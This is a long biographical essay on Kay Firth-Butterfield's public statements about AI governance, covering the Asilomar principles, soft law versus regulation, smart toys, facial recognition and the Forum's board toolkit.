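# Kay Firth-Butterfield's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI

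## Her route into AI and the 2017 interview on the Asilomar principles

Kay Firth-Butterfield is a British barrister and former part-time judge who works on AI governance, the informal norms, company policies, standards and laws that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. She moved to the United States in 2008, taught law and international relations there, then ran an ethics panel at a Texas software company. From 2017 to 2023 she headed artificial intelligence at the World Economic Forum (the Forum), the Swiss-based organisation that holds the annual Davos meeting and runs projects with companies, governments and civil society. She now advises organisations on AI through her firm, Good Tech Advisory.

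She has spoken in public about AI since at least 2015. By 2017, her interviews and talks already had much of the urgency with which she discussed generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request) after 2022, so they did not simply move from ethical principles to urgency.

### From a magazine cover to an ethics panel

Firth-Butterfield traces her interest in AI to TIME's February 2011 cover story, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", about the singularity, a hypothetical future in which technological growth escapes human control. A 2025 profile of her by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeats the projection that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2030 and that the AI in existence by 2045 would amount to about a billion times all human intelligence. In a 2024 award speech hosted on Dailymotion, she recalled that she was writing a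 book on human rights at the time and devoted its last chapter to life with such machines.

Firth-Butterfield told an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast in 2020 that she met the chair and CEO of an AI company on a ten-hour flight from Heathrow to Austin in 2014. He was already thinking about AI ethics when, she said, hardly anybody was "apart from me and the dog". As they got off the plane, he asked her to be his chief AI ethics officer.

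The company was Lucid and the man was Michael Stewart. Lucid sold applications of Cyc, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, hoping to give a machine common sense. One application matched patients to clinical trials at a Cleveland hospital, as Airhart reported in *Austin CEO talks about artificial intelligence* (2016). Cyc reasoned over a structured store of knowledge, and Firth-Butterfield told a Cambridge audience that it could show the logic behind an answer so that people could check it. The neural networks behind ChatGPT can't do this reliably. Because she started with Cyc, Firth-Butterfield may have expected explainable AI to be easier to achieve than it turned out to be.

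Her title at Lucid was Chief Officer of the Ethics Advisory Panel. London Futurists, a discussion group, gave this title and a start date of October 2014 when it announced a talk by her and Stewart at Birkbeck College. That talk, on 1 August 2015, is the earliest of her AI talks with a firm date. She had the same title when she lectured at Cambridge on 22 January 2016, according to the university's entry for Firth-Butterfield (2016), *Lucid AI’s Ethics Advisory Panel*.

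Firth-Butterfield later described her role more grandly, telling The Daily Texan, the University of Texas student newspaper, in 2024, "I became the world's first AI ethics officer." She made the same claim that year in her column for The Innovator, *The Case For Appointing A Chief AI Ethics Officer*, and her biography on the OECD's AI site repeats it. IAPP uses "first-known" instead. None of these accounts mentions anyone checking for an earlier holder of such a post.

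The claim was narrower in 2016, when the biography in CXOTalk's *Kay Firth-Butterfield, University of Texas, Austin* credited her with leading the "only public facing ethics panel" of any AI company. Elektor Magazine's *Ethics Advisory Panel Guides AI into the World* (2016) offers the closest thing to outside support, stating that Lucid "may be the first" commercial AI company with such a panel, but that remark doesn't cover her job title. The words "public facing" probably matter, since DeepMind had its own ethics board, which Firth-Butterfield herself credited in 2016 with bringing AI ethics to the media's attention. In her favor, Microsoft didn't create its full-time post in AI policy and ethics until 2018, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*. The claim is therefore plausible, but it rests on her word and that of her hosts.

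Firth-Butterfield said at Cambridge that the panel would have about twelve experts and so far had five active members. Elektor Magazine reported that it had its own budget and that, to protect its independence, its chief officer answered to the chairman of the board instead of the CEO. However, London Futurists described Stewart in August 2015 as founder, chair and CEO, and Firth-Butterfield remembers him as both chair and CEO when they met. If he still held both posts in January 2016, she was reporting to the CEO anyway. She told Kaleh, who profiled her in 2024, that she continually had to make the case for her work to business leaders and board members, and spoke of exclusion from meetings and media opportunities.

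### Soft law, standards and regulation

By November 2016 she had left Lucid to direct AI-Austin, a new collaboration between universities, industry and government. That month she appeared in CXOTalk's online interview *AI* with David Bray, then chief information officer of the US Federal Communications Commission. Asked why AI was hard for the law, she said "we are, as lawyers, always catching up". In a common law country, courts make case law only after something has happened. Legislators can act earlier, or an industry can regulate itself, which she called "vitally important". She said Europe had chosen regulation, while the United States was making slow progress through its road safety agency's attempts to govern driverless vehicles.

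Her later answers depend on the differences between these routes. Regulation consists of binding rules that public authorities make and enforce. Soft law covers principles, guidelines, toolkits and voluntary standards, which guide conduct without legal penalties. A technical standard is the most exacting kind of soft law. It describes a procedure or measurement in enough detail for an outsider to check whether a product conforms, which is not possible with a principle such as "AI systems should be safe". Firms adopt technical standards voluntarily unless a contract or statute requires them.

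Firth-Butterfield has worked on both standards and less formal guidance. From 2015 she was vice-chair of an ethical design initiative at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards. Her first title at the World Economic Forum, where she was based at the San Francisco centre, was project head of AI and machine learning, according to the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*. TIME reports that she left in April 2023 after five and a half years, which would mean she started in autumn 2017.

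She told the MIT Sloan podcast that her team worked on governance "with a small 'g'", with companies, academics, governments, international organisations and civil society. The work ranged from norms to regulation, though she said "AI, we feel, is less susceptible to regulation". Most of what she described was soft law: guidelines, workbooks and toolkits. One was an online tool for company directors. The team had surveyed board members, found that they did not understand AI "terribly well", and compiled long lists of questions for them to ask about their companies' plans.

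Government purchasing can give soft law some force, because a buyer can write a voluntary guideline into a contract and the supplier then has to comply without any new statute. The UK sent an official to San Francisco to help the team write guidelines for buying AI. In Eurasia Review's *UK Partners With World Economic Forum*, Firth-Butterfield reasons that governments buy so much that suppliers will adopt their standards even in products they sell to other customers. The World Economic Forum (2020) later reported that the UK had used the guidelines in purchasing with its business department and the Food Standards Agency, and had tested them in workshops at other departments.

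The method reaches only firms that want government business, and its adoption by departments does not show that they got better AI. TIME wrote that her advice to the UK and Brazil "made its way into law", but the Forum's account of the British case describes guidance for officials. In 2018 she said she preferred standards, which follows from the same hope that tools like these can be introduced faster than legislation.

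### What she said about the Asilomar principles

Firth-Butterfield had not yet joined the Forum when she gave the interview that best captures her early position. It was about the Asilomar AI Principles, twenty-three statements on beneficial AI that came out of a January 2017 conference in California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the conference. In the 2020 podcast, Firth-Butterfield mistakenly places Asilomar in 2015. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) confirms the January 2017 date and calls the meeting a sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. She may have confused the two conferences, or repeated the year she joined the IEEE initiative, which she had mentioned a sentence earlier.

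The organisers condensed existing reports into a draft list of principles, surveyed the participants, had small groups rework the wording and then surveyed everyone again. Each of the final twenty-three principles had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). A threshold that high favours general wording, because far more people from universities and companies can agree that prosperity should be shared than would agree on a tax.

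The Future of Life Institute, which coordinated the principles, published its *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview* the same month. The exchange is short and friendly, with no follow-up questions. Firth-Butterfield had just signed the principles because she saw them as material for more precise work and was looking for ways to use "the important discussions we are having". She named two, standards through the IEEE and "practical use cases in our community" through AI-Austin.

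Firth-Butterfield defended shared prosperity as a matter of justice. She said AI could benefit all of humanity or end up "simply exacerbating the divides" between rich and poor countries and between the haves and have-nots within them, which she called unacceptable. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also signed the principles, argued that misuse is more likely in an unequal and violent society, so sharing the gains is itself a safety measure. Neither argument includes a specific policy for governments. Firth-Butterfield said the benefits must be "available to all" but did not specify whether that meant taxes, public ownership, cheap access or something else.

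She was more pointed about autonomous weapons, saying that any arms race should be avoided, and this one above all, because the stakes were so high and the prospect of such weapons in "domestic policing is so terrifying". Almost ten years later there is still no treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree in November on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. Even a successful negotiation might not have addressed her fear about policing, since the convention deals with armed conflict.

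Privacy was the one principle she wanted to reword. The published text gives people a right to "access, manage and control the data they generate" and then cites AI's power to analyse that data. Her version puts the reason first and refers to AI's power over data in general. This matters because a system can infer a great deal about someone from data that other people have generated. But she left the right itself unchanged, so it would still cover only the data a person generates.

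She supported the principle for three reasons: she endorsed the arguments of the IEEE initiative's privacy committee, she worried about personal data in the wrong hands, and data is worth money. She said people should be able to choose when and how to sell their data "whilst being encouraged to share data for public health". These aims conflict, since anyone who can sell a medical record has a reason not to donate it, and she did not say how to resolve this.

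Firth-Butterfield's entire answer on the value alignment principle was "Yes!" Under that principle, designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems keep to human values throughout their operation. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, agreed but thought the wording too narrow. She wanted it to cover systems that work closely with people, including those where a human makes the final decision. Firth-Butterfield had raised such a case two months earlier. When Bray praised software that recommends bail decisions in California, she replied that recent research had found bias in sentencing models, with people of colour still getting heavier sentences than white people. A judge who consults a model still passes the sentence, so a principle about highly autonomous systems could miss the harm she was describing.

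Nobody asked Firth-Butterfield who would enforce the principles, and she did not raise the question. The principles name no enforcement body and set no penalties. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), their backers openly describe them as material for discussion and "aspirational goals". California's legislature endorsed them unanimously in August 2018, as the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports, but an endorsement does not oblige any company to act. Firth-Butterfield's plan to turn the principles into standards was a partial answer, because someone still has to require compliance with a standard. In November she had named legislators, the courts and the industry as candidates for that role.

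Her most revealing answer concerned the principle on AI's importance, which holds that advanced AI might change the course of life on Earth and that people should plan for it with corresponding care. She said AI "will create profound change even before it is 'advanced'" and that people plan badly for the long term because "our civil systems don't encourage it". Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who also signed the principles, was similarly worried about the near term, but he objected that talk of superhuman AI distracts from job losses and terrorism. Firth-Butterfield didn't raise that objection and instead applied the call for planning to the technology already arriving.

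She had said much the same in November 2016, with shakier numbers. She quoted McKinsey as finding that society was changing ten times faster than in the industrial revolution and at three hundred times the scale, "or roughly three thousand times". The last figure is the product of the first two, and it is hard to say what it measures. She also cited studies as showing that 47% or 52% of American jobs "will go to automation" within fifteen or twenty years, but the Oxford study behind the 47% figure estimated only the share of jobs at high risk.

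Her argument about the transition holds up better than the figures. Bray had compared AI to the arrival of the car, which put people who looked after horses out of work. Firth-Butterfield replied that a groom could move from brushing a horse to polishing a car, but moving from manual labour to writing code is a much bigger jump. She added that the industrial revolution "hurt a great deal of people over a long period", and that the AI transition looked much faster. She warned businesses that "if you don't start looking now, you will be too far behind."

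## Davos panels and press interviews, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, within a year of joining the Forum, Firth-Butterfield argued that standards were a better way to govern AI than legislation, except where vulnerable people were involved (Business Insider, *This former judge is heading the World Economic Forum's approach to AI*). By early 2020 she also wanted "some form of regulation" for facial recognition, because it affects everybody.

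### The case for standards

"AI's running fast, and we need to run as fast with governance mechanisms," Firth-Butterfield told Business Insider. She argued that standards take less time to write than laws and are easier to revise when the technology changes, and that governments can then use their purchasing power to give the standards force. She reserved formal regulation for cases where governments have to protect the most vulnerable, such as children, disabled people and the elderly.

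In early 2020, in Insider Trends' *How the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution is helping*, Firth-Butterfield gave the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as an example of slow lawmaking. By the time it took effect, she said, "it was no longer the same problem". The European Commission had proposed the law in 2012, and it applied only from 2018. But the GDPR sets general rules for personal data rather than rules for particular products, so it also covers uses that its drafters did not foresee. Firth-Butterfield also called it "really seminal legislation" and linked it to Europe's greater understanding of privacy. Paul Nemitz, who led the EU's work on the GDPR, came to the opposite conclusion about AI, saying in Boston Global Forum's *The Human Imperative* (2023), "We cannot leave AI to self-regulation and ethics alone."

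The purchasing guidelines her team wrote with the UK were her best evidence for speed. By early 2020 the team had also run pilots in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and India and Colombia were next. She hoped governments would share one set of guidelines "instead of all reinventing the wheel". Few legislatures could have copied another's statute that fast, although a pilot commits a government to much less than a statute does.

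She wanted standards to reduce bias, protect privacy, make clear who is legally accountable for harm, and let people understand how an algorithm works. Her example of bias was mortgage lending. American lenders have a long history of refusing home loans to black people, and software that learns from their decisions could do the same. Standards suit this problem fairly well, because an outsider can measure how often a program rejects different groups. They are much less useful for legal accountability. A contract can settle whether a government or its supplier pays, but when software injures someone who never signed the contract, only lawmakers or a court can decide who is liable.

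None of the four aims would do anything about jobs, although she told Business Insider that AI was a big threat to employment worldwide. She repeated her 2016 argument that the change would come much faster than the industrial revolution did, and said this left no "luxury of a long time" to soften the job losses. This time she gave no figures, which makes the warning hard to test. She proposed no remedy, perhaps because the subject was outside her remit. She told Insider Trends that her colleagues in Geneva and New York handled the future of work.

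Some technology executives were already asking for more regulation than Firth-Butterfield was. AFP's January 2018 report from Davos, *'Job-killing' robots, AI under scrutiny in Davos* (2018), describes Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, calling for more regulation of his own sector. He compared it with finance and food and said "the government's going to have to be involved". Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer and former judge, expected less of the law than he did.

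She wanted AI governed partly for commercial reasons. She feared that the public would lose trust in AI and that its benefits would then be wasted. Her examples included farm sensors that work out how much water or fertiliser a crop needs, and a DeepMind system that cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by 40%. She made a similar case to companies in WIPO's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Business Concerns*, saying that wrong decisions about AI could destroy "substantial brand value".

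### Toys that listen

When asked about the promise and perils of AI, Firth-Butterfield tended to start with toys. She thought AI could teach each child in the way that suited them, which she called "a huge game changer". To do so, a toy has to learn how the child thinks and talks, and it could end up recording everything the child says from their first words until adulthood.

She explained how internet-connected toys collect children's speech in a question-and-answer piece, the World Economic Forum's *Generation AI*. The toy connects through WiFi or a phone and sends what the child says to the supplier, whose system uses it to get better at talking to the child. The supplier probably also stores the recordings, which gives it a record of the child and of any friend or parent within earshot. The piece's example was My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that sent conversations to a voice analysis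 company. In 2017 German regulators classed the doll as an "illegal espionage apparatus" and urged parents to destroy it.

Firth-Butterfield worried more about what companies might do openly than about hackers. A political campaign could buy the data a toy collected and learn how someone had behaved since early childhood. If a doll says it is cold and the child asks for a coat, she wondered, "is that advertising?" She also asked whether a company must act when a child tells a toy about abuse or suicidal thoughts, and whether children would still invent stories about an invisible friend once they had a toy that answered them.

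She took seriously the idea that educational toys could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but passed on a warning from Kai-Fu Lee, the investor and former head of Google China, that big AI companies in the West and China would use the data for themselves. Lee had been on a panel with her at Davos on 26 January 2018, also called "Generation AI". The other speakers were Erica Kochi of UNICEF, the child development researcher Ronald Dahl, the Brazilian entrepreneur Carlos Edmar Pereira and the Kenyan film director Wanuri Kahiu. Insider Trends reproduces a photograph caption that lists all the speakers but none of their remarks.

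She mistakenly told Insider Trends that the American law on children's data exempts educational toys, so that a maker who calls a toy educational can keep what it records. The law she meant, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, has no such general exemption. It lets companies keep a child's data only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose for which they collected it. A company could perhaps argue that it needs the data for years because teaching a child takes that long, which would give her worry some basis.

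She preferred standards but needed an exception for toys, because children are easy to influence and she did not think that parents had enough training to judge these products. A further reason, which she did not give, is that parents, rather than governments, buy most toys, so public purchasing can't put pressure on the manufacturers.

In the World Economic Forum piece, she proposed that regulators certify an algorithm before a company sells it, instead of fining the company after something goes wrong. She recognized that this would be difficult for smart toys, because their AI changes with every conversation and a toy may behave differently after a month of use than it did when it was approved. Regulators would have to test the toy repeatedly or certify limits on how much it may change. She proposed neither, but she was firm that companies should not "beta test" AI on children.

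The Forum held a workshop on smart toys in May 2018, and Kochi, Bernstein and Ghei (2018), in *Generation AI*, list the five solutions that the group preferred:

- children own their data, and companies return and delete it when a child leaves
- bodies such as the IEEE write global standards
- families have a right to see the data that companies hold on them
- someone enforces the standards
- the law imposes a duty of care for the harms these devices cause

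A standards body could handle the second of the five on its own, but the last needs a legislature or a court, and the rights over data would have little effect without one. The Forum's AI team agreed to lead on some of the five.

The measures that followed were mostly soft law. In 2021 the Forum ran the Smart Toy Awards, and the musician will.i.am, who chaired the judges, said "We need to have regulations and governance around these toys". Firth-Butterfield stressed the urgency of responsible design guidelines, according to the World Economic Forum (2021). She told ThePrint that "first we must produce governance around smart toys and educational AI", which could mean either laws or voluntary standards. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *Why AI companies should develop child-friendly toys and how to incentivize them* (2022) recommended the Forum's own AI for Children Toolkit and an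 IEEE standard on digital services for children, and warned that laws might not give companies enough incentive. But Britain's statutory code on children's online services, which covers connected toys, had already come into force in September 2020, more than a year before the IEEE published that standard.

Her questions from 2018 remain relevant. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, found in recent tests that 27% of AI toys' output was not appropriate for children, including material on self-harm and drugs, even though all the toys had guardrails. It also found that the toys collect extensive data, and that most parents say they want them mainly for learning, the same promise that had attracted Firth-Butterfield. Developmental psychologists at Cambridge now want tighter regulation. The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells* describes a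 five-year-old who said "I love you" to a toy and received a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided".

### The facial recognition panel at Davos, 2019

In January 2019 Firth-Butterfield joined a Davos panel on facial recognition. Henry Blodget, the head of Business Insider's parent company, chaired it, and the other speakers were Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch, the Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Business Insider's *LIVE* assumed in its billing that the rule of law should govern the technology and asked who should set the ground rules.

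Roth accepted that facial recognition has good uses but wanted rules in place before it did serious harm, partly because rules are harder to introduce afterwards. According to Biometric Update's *Responsible use of facial biometrics in focus at World Economic Forum*, he argued that people have a kind of privacy without any law. Anyone can look at a face in a crowded street, but following one person through a city all day takes so much effort that it rarely happens, so the law hardly had to recognise privacy in public. Cameras that can identify a face remove that effort, and Roth thought the law might now have to protect that privacy.

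Schaake replied that people could no longer count on that anonymity. "It's already out there," she said. She wished the discussion had come much sooner and wanted it to include the reuse of data across systems. By 2019, 64 of 176 countries were already using facial recognition for surveillance, according to INCLO's *In Focus Facial Recognition Tech Stories* (2021), a report by a network of civil liberties organisations. But a late rule can still restrict later use. Four months after the panel, San Francisco's officials voted 8 to 1 to bar city workers from using the technology, with some room for special requests, PYMNTS reported. The vote is also evidence that binding rules are not always slow, at least when a city governs its own staff.

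Firth-Butterfield said that in her human rights work she had seen facial recognition bring major benefits in fighting human trafficking. She was particularly worried about its use in toys, because they bring a technology that people associate with streets and airports into the home. Her trafficking example is a good reason not to ban the technology outright, but it doesn't settle who may search for whom, since the same system can also be used to find protesters.

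Smith had spent the previous months asking for legislation. ITPro's *Microsoft's president says we need to regulate facial recognition* reports that in November 2018 he warned that without safeguards 2024 could look like Orwell's *1984*. In December he urged governments to pass laws, while Microsoft published principles for its own conduct. Firth-Butterfield later told Insider Trends that Smith feared for democracy if a state could watch everyone, a fear she shared. She said he also worried that a company that turned down a dubious customer would lose the sale to a competitor with lower standards. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the same point at Davos that week and said that self-regulation was not enough.

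This argument counts against her preference for standards. If a firm loses business by following its own principles, it will also lose business by following a voluntary standard that its competitors ignore. A law that binds all of them removes that disadvantage, but public purchasing removes it only for the government's own suppliers.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in the kind of regulation Smith wanted, which would let it keep selling facial recognition. More than 85 human rights groups had asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google to stop selling the technology to governments. Zee Business' *Stopping facial recognition tech will be cruel* reports that, within weeks of the panel, Smith answered that a ban on all government use "clearly goes too far" and could be cruel, because the technology also helps diagnose rare diseases. His point about the race to the bottom may still be right, and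 Roth, who had nothing to sell, also wanted regulation.

Elsewhere at the same meeting, the researcher Joy Buolamwini showed how much a company can fix without a law. After she sent IBM her findings on bias, its system's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 83.5% on the faces of darker-skinned women, and from 88% to 99.4% on those of darker-skinned men. But she added that people can misuse an accurate system, and that New York's police had used IBM's for years without disclosing it. Standards of the kind Firth-Butterfield favoured could require companies to improve accuracy, but whether the police should use the system at all is a question for law.

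### From airport security to street demonstrations

Firth-Butterfield discussed that question with CNBC in October 2019, at the India Economic Summit in New Delhi. PYMNTS reported that she distinguished government use of facial recognition from company use, and asked when a government's use stops being security and starts to invade civil liberties. She said governments might justify the technology at airports, but asked whether they also needed it to "follow us from our house to a street demonstration", according to Make Tech Easier.

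The question was a pointed one in Delhi. That June, India's Home Ministry had invited bids for a system to match faces on closed-circuit cameras against a police database, according to CNBC's story, *Governments must ensure fair and transparent use of facial recognition* (2019). India's Supreme Court had recognised a right to privacy that extends to public places, and any intrusion has to be necessary and proportionate. Within months the Carnegie Endowment (2020) concluded that Indian authorities' use of facial recognition did not meet that test. After deadly riots in Delhi in February 2020, the government said it had used the technology to identify more than 1,000 participants, according to World Politics Review's *The Troubling Rise of Facial Recognition Technology in Democracies*. The same software can also be used to follow peaceful demonstrators.

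India had also asked the Forum for help. Its government think tank, NITI Aayog, consulted the Forum on responsible AI in 2019. That work led to a document in 2021 and later to a paper on facial recognition, *Responsible AI for All* (2024).

On the company side, Firth-Butterfield asked Insider Trends what privacy shoppers have when a store tracks them and keeps a profile. She suggested that stores might process the data on site instead of sending it to the cloud. She also talked about doorbell cameras, where her two categories start to overlap. A householder buys the camera from a company to deter burglars, but a street full of them can record someone walking to a demonstration, and the police may ask for the footage. She called the cameras facial recognition, though many only record video.

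On 23 January 2020, during the Davos meeting, the German broadcaster DW published a clip of under three minutes from an interview with her, *Facial recognition reveals AI's darker sides* (2020). The written summary attributes to her the view that AI in everyday life can be unsettling. The next sentence, "That is why regulation is urgently needed", is not attributed to anyone. It may paraphrase her or be DW's own conclusion. Others were making the same demand that week, including Smith, who had said at Davos two days earlier that the time to regulate AI was now, as GeekWire reported.

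Her interview with Insider Trends from about the same time is firmer evidence. She said that she and Smith had both argued at the 2019 panel that facial recognition needed "some form of regulation". Moments earlier, she had said that the Forum's team didn't "necessarily advocate regulation" because it takes so long. She therefore still preferred standards in general but accepted law for facial recognition.

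This considerably widened the exception she had made in 2018, which depended on who might be hurt. Facial recognition in a street affects healthy adults as much as children. She did not contradict herself, because she had said only that regulation would "likely" be for the vulnerable. Her earlier reasoning should have led her to the wider exception anyway. Public purchasing works as a restraint when the government wants its suppliers to behave better, but only law can stop a government that wants to follow demonstrators, since that government can write the surveillance into the contract.

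The Forum's own work on facial recognition stayed voluntary. Her team had a project with the French government, and in 2021 the Forum, Interpol, a UN research centre and the Dutch police published a framework for using the technology in police investigations. It consists of principles and a self-assessment questionnaire for police forces (World Economic Forum, 2021). According to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties network calls for radical transparency in police use*, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a specific law on police use of the technology in March 2025.

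## Podcasts and long interviews on responsible AI, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022 Firth-Butterfield spoke mainly to business audiences about responsible AI, the practice of designing, buying and using AI so that it is safe, fair, explainable and accountable. She argued that companies go wrong mostly because they do not understand the technology. She still relied heavily on soft law, but by late 2021 she was saying plainly that AI also needed binding rules.

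### Why well-meaning companies go wrong

Firth-Butterfield gave her fullest statement from these years in a November 2020 episode of "Me, Myself, and AI", a podcast that MIT Sloan Management Review makes with the consultancy BCG. Her "small 'g'" governance could include company training courses as well as statutes.

In 2018 she had preferred standards to laws because they were quicker to write. On the podcast she based her argument on risk instead. She expected the European Union to regulate high-risk uses such as facial recognition and AI in human resources. Her team wrote toolkits and workbooks for the many other applications that, she said, businesses "want to use, but they want to use wisely". Her argument depends on someone independent deciding which uses are high-risk, since a company has an incentive to say its own are not.

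She also denied that regulation necessarily impedes innovation. One of the hosts, Sam Ransbotham of Boston College, had just described research finding that health care organisations shared more data than those in other industries because they knew what they could share. In the United States, much of that clarity comes from privacy law, so his example supports regulation at least as well as it supports soft law.

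Ransbotham doubted that companies start out with bad intentions, and Firth-Butterfield agreed. In her experience they "want to go in doing the right thing", but she feared that many were "being told to go out and get AI" without knowing what they were buying or what could go wrong. She recommended AI literacy for everyone from the board to the designers, meaning enough understanding to use AI sensibly and question its results. She mentioned a Finnish company that requires all its employees to learn something about AI, and she was still recommending this in 2026.

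Ignorance explains why a company might buy a hiring program without asking whether anyone had tested it for bias, but not why a company that knows about the bias would sell it anyway. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, puts more weight on incentives, arguing that developers are under constant pressure to cut costs and may drop ethical considerations that conflict with commercial ones. Firth-Butterfield mostly met companies that had chosen to work with the Forum, and they were probably better-intentioned than average.

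She also warned that people sometimes trust the technology too much. For example, she said judges had been "overreliant" on the machine's output in criminal sentencing, though she named no court or study. She wanted training to correct this, and it may well help judges understand how a risk score goes wrong. But even trained judges have a reason to defer to the software, because if they overrule it and release someone who then reoffends, they will have to answer for the decision.

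The same training was meant to reassure employees that the machine "is not going to take your job". Two years earlier she had called AI a big threat to employment worldwide, so she could not promise this for every employer.

Firth-Butterfield did not want listeners to think she saw AI as bad. She said she stayed in the field because of AI's potential to help discover drugs and tackle climate change. Because science fiction about AI is "almost all dystopian", the Forum had brought science fiction writers together with scientists and economists to describe futures people might want.

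She looked 15 or 20 years ahead in the conversation, to a time when AI could do much of what people do now, and near the end she remarked that "these machines are not really very clever yet". That remark dated quickly, since ChatGPT came out two years later. But it fits her 2017 statement that AI would bring profound change before it was "advanced". Sentencing software, for example, is far simpler than ChatGPT but can still affect how long someone spends in prison.

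### The toolkit for company boards

Her main example of soft law in practice was her team's toolkit for company directors. The World Economic Forum launched it on 17 January 2020, after a year of work with more than 100 companies and technology experts, according to the Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020). It has thirteen modules on subjects that boards already handle, such as audit, risk and cybersecurity. Directors can concentrate on the modules for their own committees, but the Forum's introduction to the toolkit, *Empowering AI Leadership*, strongly advises all of them to read the one on ethics.

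The worksheet in the World Economic Forum's *Governance* module gives directors a list of activities, such as writing a code of ethics for AI, training staff and supporting whistleblowers. Directors cross out any that do not apply to their company and check whether anyone already oversees the rest. They then decide whether the company needs an ethics board, and record which committee or executive approves each activity, who carries it out and who only needs to know about it. The module also has questions for later meetings, including whether managers' incentives match the new rules.

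These are sensible questions, but the company answers them itself and no outsider checks the answers. For example, directors have to judge whether an ethics board can make decisions "unimpeded by commercial interests". The module's examples of such boards include the panel that Firth-Butterfield ran at Lucid, where she may have reported to the chief executive.

The Forum appealed to directors' self-interest as well as their consciences. VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches toolkit to help corporate boards build AI-first companies* (2020) quotes a warning that neglecting ethical concerns "could drive away clients, partners, and employees". That should worry a bank with a well-known brand, but it gives a firm less reason to be careful if its customers never find out that it uses AI.

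*The World Economic Forum Jumps On the Artificial Intelligence Bandwagon* (Forbes, 2020) praised the glossary and the definition of bias in the Forum's guide for directors, and accepted that such a guide had to be high-level. The columnist was less impressed by the introduction's history of AI, which credits recent progress to a new way of building systems that learn. He pointed out that deep learning already existed in the 1980s, but the computers of the time could not run it. He also quoted the saying that "standards are so important that everyone wants one of their own" in response to yet more guidance on ethics.

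Firth-Butterfield said in *On Responsible AI*, a written interview for the website ODBMS Industry Watch, that the toolkit had been downloaded more than 50,000 times by about September 2021 and that many boards had found it useful. The toolkit reached a lot of people, but some may have been consultants or students rather than directors, and a download does not mean that a board changed anything. A count of boards that made a committee responsible for AI after using the toolkit would be much better evidence of its effect.

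Boards still get much the same advice. EqualAI (2026), an American non-profit, urges them to set up strong oversight early. It also warns that, under recent court decisions, directors may be liable if they ignore clear red flags or delay action on known compliance problems. A voluntary toolkit could therefore have some indirect legal force, because directors who have worked through its questions will find it harder to claim ignorance.

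On the podcast, Firth-Butterfield had promised a similar guide for senior executives. The World Economic Forum published it in January 2022, according to its *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022). According to the business school INSEAD, she said that executives most needed to understand "the art of the possible with AI" while identifying its main risks.

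### Ten themes in 190 sets of principles

People had often asked Firth-Butterfield whose ethics she was talking about. She told the podcast that the Forum had looked at more than 190 sets of AI principles, from Beijing's to Asilomar's, and found "about 10 things that were ubiquitous", including safety, accountability, transparency and human-machine interaction. She described them as things "we care about as human beings, wherever we are in the world".

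The total is roughly right. Two months later a World Economic Forum fact sheet, *Launch of the Global AI Action Alliance* (2021), gave the number of organisations with such principles as over 175. "Ubiquitous" is harder to defend. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven values and found none that appeared in all of them, so adding another hundred documents could not make any of these values universal. Transparency came closest, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Only five of the eleven values appeared in more than half the documents, and solidarity appeared in six.

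The result depends on how broadly researchers define a theme. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld, of Harvard, recalled noticing the same vocabulary in one set of principles after another and wondering "how similar was it really?" She and her colleagues compared 36 prominent documents and grouped their principles under eight broad themes, one of which, fairness and non-discrimination, appeared in every document. In *Ethical AI*, Axente and Golbin of the consultancy PwC arrived at ten principles that "the world (mostly) agrees on". Firth-Butterfield's claim would have been about right if she had also said "mostly".

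The phrase "Wherever we are in the world" is also too broad. The United States and Britain produced more than a third of the documents that Jobin and colleagues studied, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

A more serious objection is that people can agree on a word and mean different things by it. Two mortgage lenders may both promise fairness. One makes sure it approves black and white applicants at the same rate, while the other applies the same credit test to everyone and accepts whatever rates result. Each can call the other unfair, and agreeing on the principle does not settle which lender is right. Mittelstadt argues that such words hide political and ethical conflicts, which become apparent only when someone has to build a system.

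He also doubts that principles change behaviour without enforcement. Doctors can lose their licence for breaking professional rules, but most software developers don't need a licence. He cites a review of research on professional codes, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes worked only when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. He suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

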